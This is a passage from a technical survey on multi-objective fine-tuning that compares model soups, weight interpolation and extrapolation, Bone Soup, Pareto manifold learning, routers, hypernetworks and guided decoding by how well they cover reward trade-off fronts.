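In the walking task, the reward was a simulated humanoid's speed minus α times a measure of effort. One endpoint was trained with α = 0 and the other with α = 1. A network retrained with α = 0.5 was slightly above the soup's front. This shows a gap near the middle of the front, but no other values of α were tested.

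A tie can also mean that neither method improved on the starting network. In another task, networks had to locate objects in photographs from a description, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Averaging the three specialists gave about the same accuracy across sizes as the network they all started from. Retraining on all three rewards did no better.

Rame and colleagues also estimated how many retraining runs it takes to match a two-run soup. They averaged the best weighted sum available to each user, with μ uniformly distributed across users, and found that retraining needed many more than two runs. The calculation favours the soup in one respect, because for each number of runs it averages over every choice of preference vectors from a grid of eleven, including choices bunched at one end, whereas a developer doing three runs would space them out.

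### Other groups' comparisons on language models

In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) used soups and retraining as baselines for their own method on three language tasks. At mixed preferences, retraining did better on the Beaver task and an assistant task, while the soup did better on summaries. They trained the soups with three seeds but ran retraining only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, these results are less favourable to soups than those of the original language experiments.

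They also measured how much utility users lose when λ is set to μ, compared with an oracle that picks the best coefficient. The largest loss was 24.7% of the attainable utility, on the summary task. Setting λ to μ had lost little in the original captioning experiment, but a loss this large could make good coverage look poor, so a fair test has to search for λ.

Kong and colleagues argue that even the best fixed λ is a compromise between prompts. A harmless question and a risky one have different fronts, so their best coefficients differ even under the same preference. A soup applies one λ to both, whereas a network retrained on a weighted sum can learn to be mostly helpful on some prompts and mostly cautious on others. Using a single λ is therefore a plausible source of coverage error for assistants, whose prompts vary much more than photographs to be captioned.

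### Reward against distance from the starting model

A KL penalty trades reward against closeness to the starting model, and staying close also helps a model keep its earlier abilities. We can treat this as a problem with two rewards, the original one and the negative KL divergence from the starting model. The starting model already maximizes the second reward, so it can serve as that reward's endpoint without further training.

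Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, studied this trade-off with Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned two copies on the same reward, with the prompts in a different order, merged the copies, and interpolated between the starting model and the merged one. The resulting front lay above the reward and KL values that the two copies had passed through during training. Merging up to five copies raised the front further. Repeating the procedure from a point 30% of the way from the starting model to the merged one also raised it, although human-style preference comparisons with other models stopped improving after the third round.

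The quadratic model predicts a front that bulges like this. KL is at its minimum at the start, so 30% of the way along the line it has reached only about 9% of its final value. If the reward is a concave quadratic along the line and doesn't peak before the end, between 30% and 51% of its gain has occurred by that point. The bulge therefore doesn't show that the interpolated models are Pareto-optimal. The comparison with training trajectories doesn't show this either, because models partway through training aren't optimized for the most reward at their current KL. A closer test would be to retrain with many penalty strengths and give each run as much computation as the merged models used in total.

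The merging step is also relevant to ordinary soups. The two copies' task vectors were almost at right angles. Averaging two perpendicular vectors of equal length gives one that is 71% as long, so the merged model moves back towards the starting point. Ramé and colleagues found that plain averaging lowered KL but improved the reward less. They preferred spherical interpolation, which follows an arc and preserves the length. At the midpoint, it multiplies each perpendicular task vector by 0.71 instead of 0.5. In the earlier example with endpoints (1, 0) and (0, 1), this would move the merged solution from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.71, 0.71) and raise both rewards from 0.75 to about 0.91.

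The shrinkage also complicates comparisons between soups and retraining, because a soup that scores slightly below a retrained model may be closer to the initial model. A plot of the two trained rewards doesn't show this distance, even though the KL penalty was part of the objective for both methods.

### Accuracy against calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) interpolated between pre-trained language models and the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, instruction tuning raised the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53 and lowered its accuracy from 42.4% to 39.8%.

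On these two measures alone, the pre-trained model dominates the tuned one, so there is no trade-off between the endpoints. Some merged models, however, were more accurate than both. For the 12-billion and 27-billion models, the best merge beat the tuned model by more than 4 points and also beat the pre-trained model. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern on a set of hard science questions. A merge with λ = 0.7 on the tuned model scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the pre-trained model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model.

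This result is mixed for coverage. Neither endpoint has the highest accuracy, so the path criterion fails at the accuracy end. A developer can discard the tuned model and any nearby merges that are both less accurate and worse calibrated than the best merge. But they become useful again if instruction-following is a third goal, because it improved as λ rose. Toxicity, which Hu and colleagues measured separately, increased towards the pre-trained model. Which merges a developer should keep therefore depends on goals other than accuracy and calibration.

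Hu and colleagues mainly used spherical interpolation, and also tested two other merging methods, including linear interpolation. All three gave fronts above the chord between the endpoints, but the curves differed. Wherever one curve lies below another, the lower one isn't the front, so we can learn little from the shape of a single merged front about how much better a model could be. Hu and colleagues compared the merges with the endpoints and with each other, but not with models trained for particular compromises.

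### Correctness against efficiency in code

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, came closer to a direct test by training six models for comparison, all from the same starting model. The models wrote programs for competitive programming problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test with an input shorter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Each model was trained with a different threshold, from 100 characters up to no limit. Slow programs can pass when the threshold is low, but higher thresholds add tests with longer inputs, which require an efficient algorithm.

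They then ran all the models on the full tests and counted two kinds of failure: exceeding the time or memory limit, and giving a wrong answer or crashing. Training with stricter tests made the models write faster programs but also more wrong ones. On hard problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a threshold of 1,000 exceeded the limits on 17.3% of attempts and was incorrect on 37.5%. With no threshold, the figures were 8.7% and 49.0%. These are averages over three seeds, and the differences are much larger than the variation between seeds.

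Interpolating between the loosest and strictest models produced the same curve as the separately trained models. As λ rose, failures shifted smoothly from slow programs to incorrect ones, while the share of problems solved barely changed. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model with partial credit equal to the average of the six rewards, and it fell on the same curve, no better than the others.

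However, the agreement is partly arithmetic. Each program gets exactly one label, so if the share of solved problems stays fixed and few programs are unreadable, the two failure rates must add up to a constant. Any model with the same solve rate then falls on the same line. The experiment does show that the solve rate didn't collapse between the endpoints and that λ controlled the mix of failures. Replacing the middle half of one endpoint's layers with the other's also reproduced the whole shift, and every spliced model stayed on the curve, so the straight path in weight space wasn't special.

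Although the average was flat, the set of hard problems the models solved changed considerably with λ. Across a wide range of λ, the models always solved 24.4% of the hard problems, never solved 28.5%, and solved the remaining 47.2% only at some values. Two models with nearly the same average rewards can therefore be useful for different problems.

### Coefficients outside the interval from 0 to 1

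Zheng and colleagues also extended the line past its ends. From λ = −0.5 to 1.5, the solve rate stayed nearly flat and the trade-off continued, with models beyond λ = 1 producing fewer slow programs than any trained model. On problems that both the λ = 2 model and the strict endpoint solved, the λ = 2 model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. Further out, the models increasingly ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer.

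For the quadratic rewards discussed earlier, going past an endpoint never helps, because each endpoint maximizes its own reward and both rewards fall beyond it. Successful extrapolation therefore suggests that an endpoint wasn't the best available on the measure in question. That makes sense here, because the strict model was trained to pass all tests, and reducing slow programs was only one way to do so. The success of extrapolation also means that the interval from 0 to 1 doesn't cover one end of the trade-off. No trained model reaches that far, so it is unknown whether the extrapolated models are close to the best possible there.

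Other pairs of endpoints gave less encouraging results. Zheng and colleagues interpolated between two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained to succeed on a single attempt and the other to succeed at least once in eight. Interpolation gave a smooth curve, but extrapolating to λ = −0.5 and 1.5 worsened performance both on one attempt and on a hundred. Hu and colleagues found that extrapolating beyond the instruction-tuned model ruined performance. Accuracy in their larger models peaked near the middle of the line, well before the tuned endpoint.

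### What predicts good coverage

The captioning results fit the pattern mentioned earlier, that soups do better against retraining when the rewards are similar. The soup clearly beat retraining on BLEU4 with ROUGE, matched it on BLEU1 with ROUGE, and did worse on BLEU1 with METEOR. This pattern may come from noise reduction rather than better coverage. When two rewards are almost the same, averaging the endpoints is almost a model soup in the original sense, which averages several runs on one objective and often beats each of them by reducing noise. A single retrained run doesn't get this benefit. Giving both methods the same number of runs to average at each preference would separate the two effects.

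The distance between the endpoints plausibly predicts how well interpolated networks cover the front, but these experiments hardly test this. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) argues that if the specialists differ too much, the merged model can do badly on every reward. The theory and the supervised experiments described earlier also suggest this. Among models trained on rewards, though, longer training didn't harm the soups of Rame and colleagues, and it improved the merged models in *WARP*. The angle between task vectors is not much use for detecting conflicting rewards, because in the Gemma experiments it was already close to 90° for two runs on the same reward.

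The evidence on model size is more consistent. In the Gemma 3 family (1 to 27 billion parameters), merging improved accuracy only marginally for the small models and most for the two largest. Accuracy also varied more smoothly with λ in the larger models, and the best λ settled at around 0.4 to 0.5. In the code experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model tolerated more extrapolation than the 7-billion one. The soup that did badly against retraining in the *SURF* experiments came from a model with only half a billion parameters.

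None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size. The two code models came from different developers and had different earlier training, and the Gemma results compare merges with their parents instead of with retrained models. Large models also don't guarantee a good merge, since merging eight specialists with 14 billion parameters each still severely hurt performance on the pronoun task. A convincing test would compare soups with models retrained on the same rewards, at several sizes, to see whether the gap shrinks as size grows.

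## Building a better family when the straight line fails

A rewarded soup trains each endpoint on one reward, joins the endpoints by a straight line and moves every weight the same fraction of the way along it. Changing any of these choices gives a different family, but usually requires more training or searching. A bigger change is to stop interpolating and train one network that takes the preference vector as an input.

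### Endpoints trained on mixtures of rewards

Xie and colleagues' method, Bone Soup, trains as many networks as a rewarded soup, but trains each on a mixture of rewards that favours one. With n rewards, the mixture for network i has a share b of reward i, where b is between 1/2 and 1, and the rest is split evenly among the other rewards. These shares form a matrix B, with b on the diagonal and (1 − b)/(n − 1) everywhere else.

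If we average the endpoints with coefficients λ, the same average of their training mixtures is Bλ. Xie and colleagues choose the λ that makes this equal to the user's preference vector, so λ = B⁻¹μ. With two rewards, that is

λ = (μ − 1 + b)/(2b − 1).

At b = 1 this reduces to λ = μ, the usual rule for a rewarded soup.

In their quadratic example with b = 0.6, the endpoints are the best solutions for μ = 0.4 and μ = 0.6, at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). For μ = 0.5, λ is 1/2 and the merged point is (2, −0.58), very close to the best solution, (2, −0.6).

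But for μ below 0.4 or above 0.6, the formula gives a λ outside the interval from 0 to 1. At μ = 0 it gives −2, so the merged solution is three times the first endpoint minus twice the second. This puts it at (1, 0.06), while the best solution for the first reward is (1, 1). The table shows how much weighted reward is lost with several families in this example, compared with the best solution for each μ.

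| Family | μ = 0 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | Average over all μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup, λ = μ | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.509 |
| Rewarded soup, best λ | 0 | 0.257 | 0 | 0.156 |
| Bone Soup, b = 0.8 | 0.498 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.054 |
| Bone Soup, b = 0.6 | 0.874 | 0.001 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| Chain of three networks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.058 |

Bone Soup does much better in the middle and worse at both ends. Searching for λ would reduce the losses at the ends but not remove them, because the line through the new endpoints doesn't pass through either single-reward optimum.

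The method in the last row keeps the two end networks, adds a third trained at μ = 0.5, and interpolates only between neighbours, as Rame and colleagues did for captioning. Its largest loss at any μ is 0.21, compared with 0.95 for the rewarded soup with λ = μ. With five evenly spaced networks, the largest loss falls to 0.034. On a smooth Pareto curve, halving the spacing roughly quarters the distance between the chord and the curve, and the loss grows with the square of that distance. Each halving therefore divides the loss by about 16 once the networks are close enough together.

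*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that Bone Soup beats a rewarded soup with λ = μ over a range of preferences centred on μ = 1/2. The range is √(2b² − 2b + 1) wide, which is always at least 0.7. For b = 0.6, it runs from 0.14 to 0.86. However, the proof assumes that each reward falls off equally fast in all directions. The two Hessians are then proportional, so the rewarded soup's segment is already the whole Pareto set, and searching for λ would reduce its loss to zero. The theorem therefore compares two rules for choosing λ and doesn't show that Bone Soup covers more of the front.

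The experiments are better evidence on coverage. Xie and colleagues trained T5-large, a fairly small language model, to write long answers to questions. Bone Soup raised the hypervolume from 0.28 to 0.35 for factuality and relevance, from 0.82 to 0.86 for completeness and relevance, and from 0.17 to 0.20 for factuality and completeness. A poor match between λ and μ can't explain these gains, because the rewarded soup's hypervolume counts eleven networks spread along its whole segment, whichever preference each one is meant for. Bone Soup also stayed ahead when the researchers repeated training with three seeds.

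Merging the same endpoints with λ = μ worked much less well. It did worse than a rewarded soup on factuality and completeness, and only slightly better on the other two pairs. We should expect this, because such a family never goes beyond its endpoints and so covers only the middle of the front.

At the extremes, the results contradict the quadratic example. The extrapolated Bone Soup models beat the single-reward endpoints on the rewards those endpoints were trained for, so the single-reward endpoints were far from optimal. One reason is that training on a single reward was less stable. When Xie and colleagues trained for factuality alone, the KL divergence from the starting model soon reached the limit at which training stops, and the model ended up less factual than one trained on a mixture. Part of Bone Soup's advantage may therefore come from better training, and it could shrink if someone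 stabilised the single-reward runs.

After merging, Xie and colleagues also move the model 10% to 50% further from the starting model, choosing the amount on validation data. This improved the front. Rewarded soups don't include this step, but they could.

If b is fixed in advance, Bone Soup needs no more training runs than a rewarded soup, but every run has to compute all the rewards. Trying three values of b, each for a fifth of the usual training, increases total training by 60%. Eight other matrices, built mostly at random, also ranked above the rewarded soup on all three pairs of rewards, so the exact mixture seems to matter less than mixing the rewards at all.

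### Training the whole segment

Bone Soup optimises its endpoints and hopes that the solutions between them are good. Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2022), in *Pareto Manifold Learning*, optimise the solutions between the endpoints directly. With two rewards, they look for the endpoints that maximise the average over λ of

(1 − λ)R₁(θ_λ) + λR₂(θ_λ), where θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂.

Each training step draws a random λ, builds the interpolated network, and computes the gradient of the weighted sum at that network. The first endpoint then moves by 1 − λ times this gradient and the second by λ times it. To make training steadier, Dimitriadis and colleagues use several values of λ for each batch of data. They can also add a penalty when a network closer to one endpoint does worse on that endpoint's task than a network farther from it.

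In the quadratic example, with λ drawn uniformly, the straight segment with the lowest average loss when λ = μ runs from (1, 0.27) to (3, −1.18). Its average loss is 0.054, almost the same as Bone Soup's with b = 0.8. Its loss is higher at the ends, at 0.53 for μ = 0 and 0.13 for μ = 1. Drawing more values of λ near 0 and 1 would reduce those losses but increase the loss in the middle.

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of continuous functions on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any ε > 0, some large enough ReLU network has two weight settings such that the segment between them passes within ε of every function on the list. The two settings need to differ only in the biases of the first layer, the constants that its neurons add to their inputs. Interpolating then changes each bias in proportion to λ, which has the same effect as giving the network λ as an extra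 input. A large enough network with that input can approximate any continuous function of the original input and λ.

This argument also works for a continuous range of behaviours. If the best behaviour changes continuously along the front, some large network has a straight segment that nearly reproduces the whole range. The fundamental obstacle to coverage is therefore finding the right endpoints, not the straightness of the line. The theorem doesn't show that any training method finds them, and it doesn't apply to endpoints that developers fine-tuned separately.

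Dimitriadis and colleagues check a segment by testing networks spaced along it, and they count a network as Pareto-optimal if no nearby network dominates it. On CityScapes, a set of street photographs, the tasks were to label the objects in a scene and estimate their distance. The table gives results averaged over three seeds. Overlap with the correct labels is in per cent.

| Method | Label overlap (higher is better) | Distance error (lower is better) |
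|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 70.96 | 0.0141 |
| One network, equal weights | 70.12 | 0.0192 |
| Best on the jointly trained segment | 70.35 | 0.0141 |

The segment's two figures are the best among the networks sampled from it, so they may not belong to the same network. Both are close to the specialists' figures. This experiment drew λ from a distribution that puts about 95% of the draws between 0.25 and 0.75. That helped training converge, but training rarely sampled networks near the ends of the segment.

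The method needs only one training run, but it must hold a complete network for each task in memory. *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* (Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret, 2024) reduces the memory needed by sharing most of the weights. Each layer has one full matrix W, common to all preferences, and a low-rank change AᵢBᵢ for each task. The layer's weights are W plus a multiple of Σ λᵢAᵢBᵢ. For a matrix with a million entries, two changes of rank 4 add 16,000 numbers in total, instead of a million per task. On CityScapes the whole network needed 4.2% more memory than an ordinary one, about a twenty-fourth of the overhead of the full-size method, and Dimitriadis and colleagues report better performance too.

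They also replace the random draws with a fixed schedule. Two random draws in a row can both fall near the same endpoint, leaving the other task with almost no training. The schedule uses evenly spread preferences, starting near equal weighting of the tasks and moving toward the extremes, so that the shared weights learn general features before the adapters specialise. Training can also start from an existing multi-task model, and the method then extends the front around that model's trade-off.

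### Curved paths

In the quadratic example, every straight segment has some loss because the Pareto set is curved. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Tradeoffs through Mode Connectivity for Multi-Task Learning*, train a curved path instead. Earlier research on mode connectivity often used Bézier curves, which are polynomials shaped by a few control points. Zhou and colleagues use non-uniform rational B-splines, more flexible curves in which each control point also has a weight that sets how strongly it pulls the curve toward it.

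The quadratic example shows why this could help. Its Pareto curve has y = (1 − 5μ)/(1 + 3μ), which no polynomial equals. A rational curve with control points (1, 1), (1.4, −0.6) and (3, −1) and pulls of 1, 2.5 and 4 reproduces the Pareto set exactly, so one extra set of weights removes the coverage error. A real network, in which the ratio of the two curvatures takes many values, would need more control points, and nobody knows how many.

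Even when loss is low everywhere along a path, the trade-off may change erratically, which would make the path less useful. Zhou and colleagues therefore add an objective that orders the trade-offs along the path, and they group the tasks when there are many. They report the best results to date on the main multi-task datasets. However, those results aren't evidence of a PCS, because they aim to find one desired trade-off efficiently and explicitly contrast this with covering the whole front.

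### More than one coefficient

A developer who already has two separately trained endpoints can get a larger family by moving some weights further than others from one endpoint toward the other. By the earlier formulas for quadratic rewards, using a separate coefficient for each weight recovers the whole Pareto set if both Hessians are diagonal, but may not if either isn't.

Using one coefficient per layer is a practical compromise. It works well if the ratio of the two curvatures is nearly the same for all weights in a layer. Xie and colleagues mention AdaMerging, which learns such coefficients without labelled data, but point out that it is meant to produce one good multi-task model rather than a family that users can control.

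Extra coefficients also make the search harder. A family with fifty coefficients has fifty dimensions, while a front for two rewards has only one, so most settings are dominated. *MAP*, the method Li and colleagues tested on merged image models, uses only one coefficient per task vector. The coefficients don't have to sum to 1, so when two improvements hardly conflict, a developer can add both task vectors in full instead of halving each by averaging.

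To find good coefficients c, Li and colleagues use the quadratic fits described earlier, which approximate each task's metric M by

M(c) ≈ e + bᵀc + ½cᵀAc.

With n tasks, each quadratic has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 unknowns, which is 6 for two tasks and 45 for eight. Ordinary linear regression can fit it unless it includes a sigmoid. A genetic algorithm then searches the quadratics for undominated settings, which takes very little compute because it doesn't run any networks. The developer can re-evaluate the most promising settings with the real metric.

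In a test on eight tasks, a direct search of 250 settings found none that kept at least 65% of the specialist's accuracy on every other task, while the fitted quadratics led to some. For two or three tasks, one variant chooses each new batch of merges where the fit is least certain. Another merges the networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. At eight tasks this is about 250 times faster, but the developer has to know the user's preferences while merging, and the method no longer gives a full front.

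Because the fits cover only merged networks, even a perfect fit wouldn't establish a PCS.

### Routing by preference and routing by input

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Pareto Set Approximation via Weight-Ensembling Mixture of Experts*, let small networks called routers choose the coefficients. A router takes the preference vector and outputs one coefficient per task vector for its own part of the model. For a given part, the merged weights are

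φ₀ + w₁(μ)τ₁ + … + wₙ(μ)τₙ,

where φ₀ are the pre-trained weights, τᵢ are the task vectors and the wᵢ are the router's outputs. In the quadratic example, routers for x and y could learn the exact fractions, μ and 4μ/(1 + 3μ), and would then trace the whole Pareto curve.

Tang and colleagues draw a random preference at each step and train only the routers, which have a few hundred parameters in total. Training takes a few minutes with two tasks. Once a user chooses a preference, the developer computes the merged weights and removes the routers, so the final model takes no more compute to run than an endpoint. Tang and colleagues tested the method on CLIP image models and GPT-2. The basic version uses routers only for the feed-forward layers and merges the rest of the network with one fixed coefficient.

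They also prove an error bound, but it does little to establish coverage. It guarantees that every reward vector on the family's own front is within some distance of a vector on the true front. A family containing a single Pareto-optimal network would satisfy this with a distance of zero. Coverage requires the converse, that every vector on the true front is near one that the family achieves. The bound also depends on the unknown distance between the merged weights and Pareto-optimal ones.

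A router can instead choose a specialist for each prompt. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) compares routing with interpolation between language-model adapters fine-tuned on different tasks. On data that mixed both tasks, the interpolated models seemed to be linearly connected, with no rise in loss along the line, but sending each input to the right specialist gave better results.

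This works because the two tasks have different inputs, so no input requires a compromise between the specialists. When rewards conflict over a single answer, as helpfulness and harmlessness can for a risky request, choosing one expert can't satisfy both. A router can still vary the compromise from prompt to prompt, which Kong and colleagues argue a fixed λ fails to do. However, the developer has to keep all the specialists available.

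### Networks that take the preference as input

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. If it takes the preference vector as input, training it on random preferences gives a continuous family of any shape. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that interpolation is the simplest case, because it generates weights with a linear formula.

The main problem with hypernetworks is their size. Tang and colleagues estimate that a hypernetwork with one hidden layer of 100 neurons needs about a billion weights to generate a network with 10 million. Generating the weights in chunks helps, but according to Dimitriadis and colleagues it still doubles the memory needed for training.

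Feeding the preference vector into the main network along with the data avoids this problem. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested one such method, COSMOS, on images of overlapping digits and on census data, and found that its results didn't follow the requested preferences. On CityScapes, its distance error was 0.0539, almost four times that of their segment. They also tested a hypernetwork, which gave only a narrow range of trade-offs on the two smaller datasets, and left it out of the CityScapes test because it didn't scale. However, they were comparing these methods with their own, and they trained the baselines for fewer epochs than the original papers had. The preference-conditioned network of He and colleagues did reach the known front of its task.

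Rewards-in-Context puts the desired rewards in a language model's prompt and trains the model in two supervised stages. Xie and colleagues compared it with Bone Soup. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Rewards-in-Context had a hypervolume of 0.45, against 1.24 for Bone Soup. On summaries it was ahead, with 1.23 against 1.12, but only 6 of its 11 models were undominated. Also on summaries, both rewards moved in the requested direction for 82% of pairs of preferences with Rewards-in-Context and for all pairs with Bone Soup. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that language models have trouble with small numerical differences in a prompt.

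Even an ideal, fully flexible conditioned network will miss some trade-offs if training maximises a weighted sum for each random preference. It reproduces the solutions that perfect retraining would find, and those skip any dents in the front. Reaching the missing trade-offs takes a different scalarisation, such as the smooth Tchebycheff utility of Kubo and colleagues. Tang and colleagues offer a similar choice for their routers, with one training strategy based on weighted sums and another that searches for a Pareto-optimal solution in the proportions the user asks for.

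### Merging and then guiding

The approaches above produce a single network. Xie and colleagues first build a Bone Soup for the user's preference, then add a value model that corrects the merged model's output during generation. For every possible next token, the value model estimates how well the finished response will score. The method then multiplies each token's probability by exp(γV), where V is the estimate and γ sets the strength of the guidance.

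They get the estimates in two ways. An explicit value model learns to predict the final reward from a partial response, and training it took about 22 GPU hours per reward. An implicit one uses the difference between a fine-tuned model's log-probability and the starting model's, so it needs no further training. With several rewards, they also average the weights of the value models, so only one guide has to run. Generating each token then requires running two models with an explicit guide, or three with an implicit one.

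The table gives hypervolumes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Method | Helpfulness and humour | Faithfulness and summary quality | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8.39 | 2.03 | 5.84 |
| Log-probability interpolation | 8.22 | 2.02 | 6.22 |
| Rewarded soup | 8.54 | 2.05 | 6.05 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 3.52 | 2.65 | 1.99 |
| Bone Soup | 9.46 | 2.56 | 6.87 |
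| Bone Soup, merged implicit guide | 9.65 | 2.72 | 7.17 |
| Bone Soup, merged explicit guide | 10.09 | 2.50 | 7.04 |
| Bone Soup, separate explicit guides | 10.95 | 2.58 | 7.18 |

The explicit guides help most with humour, where keeping them separate also works clearly better than merging them. On summaries, the merged explicit guide makes the front slightly worse, while the merged implicit guide achieves its largest gain, about 6%. Retraining looks weak partly because it contributed only five or six undominated networks, while the rewarded soups contributed seven to eleven.

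The size of the gains depends on the reference point. On summaries, Bone Soup's hypervolume is 25% higher than the rewarded soup's in this table. In what appears to be the same comparison in the original Bone Soup paper, the hypervolume is 0.61 for the rewarded soup and 1.12 for Bone Soup, a gain of 84%.

The implicit guide may also raise the rewards simply by moving the model further from its starting point. Suppose the merged model π acts both as the base and as the guide. The guided log-probability is then

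log π + γ(log π − log π_ref) = log π_ref + (1 + γ)(log π − log π_ref),

up to normalisation. By the earlier formula for KL-penalised training, this is roughly the policy we would get by dividing the penalty's strength by 1 + γ. A fair test would compare the guided model with a soup whose endpoints had the weaker penalty from the start.

Guidance can't make up for a bad base model. When Xie and colleagues guided one fixed model instead of a Bone Soup, the results stayed in a small region of the front at every strength they tried. More searching did help on summaries, where considering four continuations at a time raised the hypervolume to 2.93 but nearly doubled the running time.

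### The methods compared

The table assumes n rewards. "Networks run" counts those needed to answer a prompt once the user has chosen a preference.

| Method | Training | Networks run | Shape of the family | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | n runs | 1 | flat, between single-reward endpoints | a PCS for quadratics with proportional Hessians |
| Bone Soup | n runs, plus short trials to choose b | 1 | flat, extended beyond its endpoints | beats λ = μ for middling preferences, under the same assumption |
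| Chain of networks (two rewards) | one run per network | 1 | connected straight segments | for smooth curves, error shrinks as networks are added |
| Pareto manifold learning | one run with n full networks | 1 | flat, optimised as a whole | a good segment exists in a large enough network |
| Low-rank version | one run with n adapters | 1 | flat, optimised as a whole | same |
| Spline path | training of the control points | 1 | curve | none for coverage |
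| *MAP* | n runs, then evaluations only | 1 | all combinations of n task vectors | none beyond the merged family |
| Routing by preference | n runs, plus a few minutes for the routers (two tasks) | 1 | curved, with separate coefficients for each part | error bound that doesn't ensure coverage |
| Routing by input | n runs, plus a way to choose | 1 per input, with all n stored | one specialist for each input | none for coverage |
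| Hypernetwork | one run of a much larger network | 1 | any continuous shape | none for what training finds |
| Preference in the input | one run, sometimes in stages | 1 | whatever the network learns | none for what training finds |
| Merging with a merged guide | n runs, plus n value models if explicit | 2 or 3 | Bone Soup, corrected token by token | none for coverage |
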